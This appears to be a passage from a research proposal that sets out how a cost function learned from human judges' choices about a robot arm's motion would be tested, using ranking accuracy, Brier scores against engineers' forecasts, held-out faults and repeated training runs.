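The cost function should have to predict held-out choices better than a simpler forecast based on jerk alone. The researchers should also show judges some pairs twice, because the consistency of their choices limits how accurate any model could be. The predicted ranking of the five agents would fail if it got fewer than nine of the ten pairs they form right, since a random order gets nine or more right only 4% of the time.

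The fault forecast could be compared with forecasts from engineers who know the task but have not seen the cost function. A suitable measure is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the fault appears and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the fault appears and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The forecast would fail if its score were no better than the engineers'. At least some of the faults should be absent from the clips used for fitting, since otherwise the cost function could just reproduce what judges had already rejected. Inspectors should check the arm with sensors as well as video, and score any serious fault missing from the list as a forecast of 0%.

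The repeated runs would also help explain a failed prediction. If agents trained on the same people's choices behaved alike but differed from the simulated ones, the model of the judge would probably be wrong. If they differed from one another as much as from the simulated ones, even a perfect model of the judge could not have predicted what each would do.
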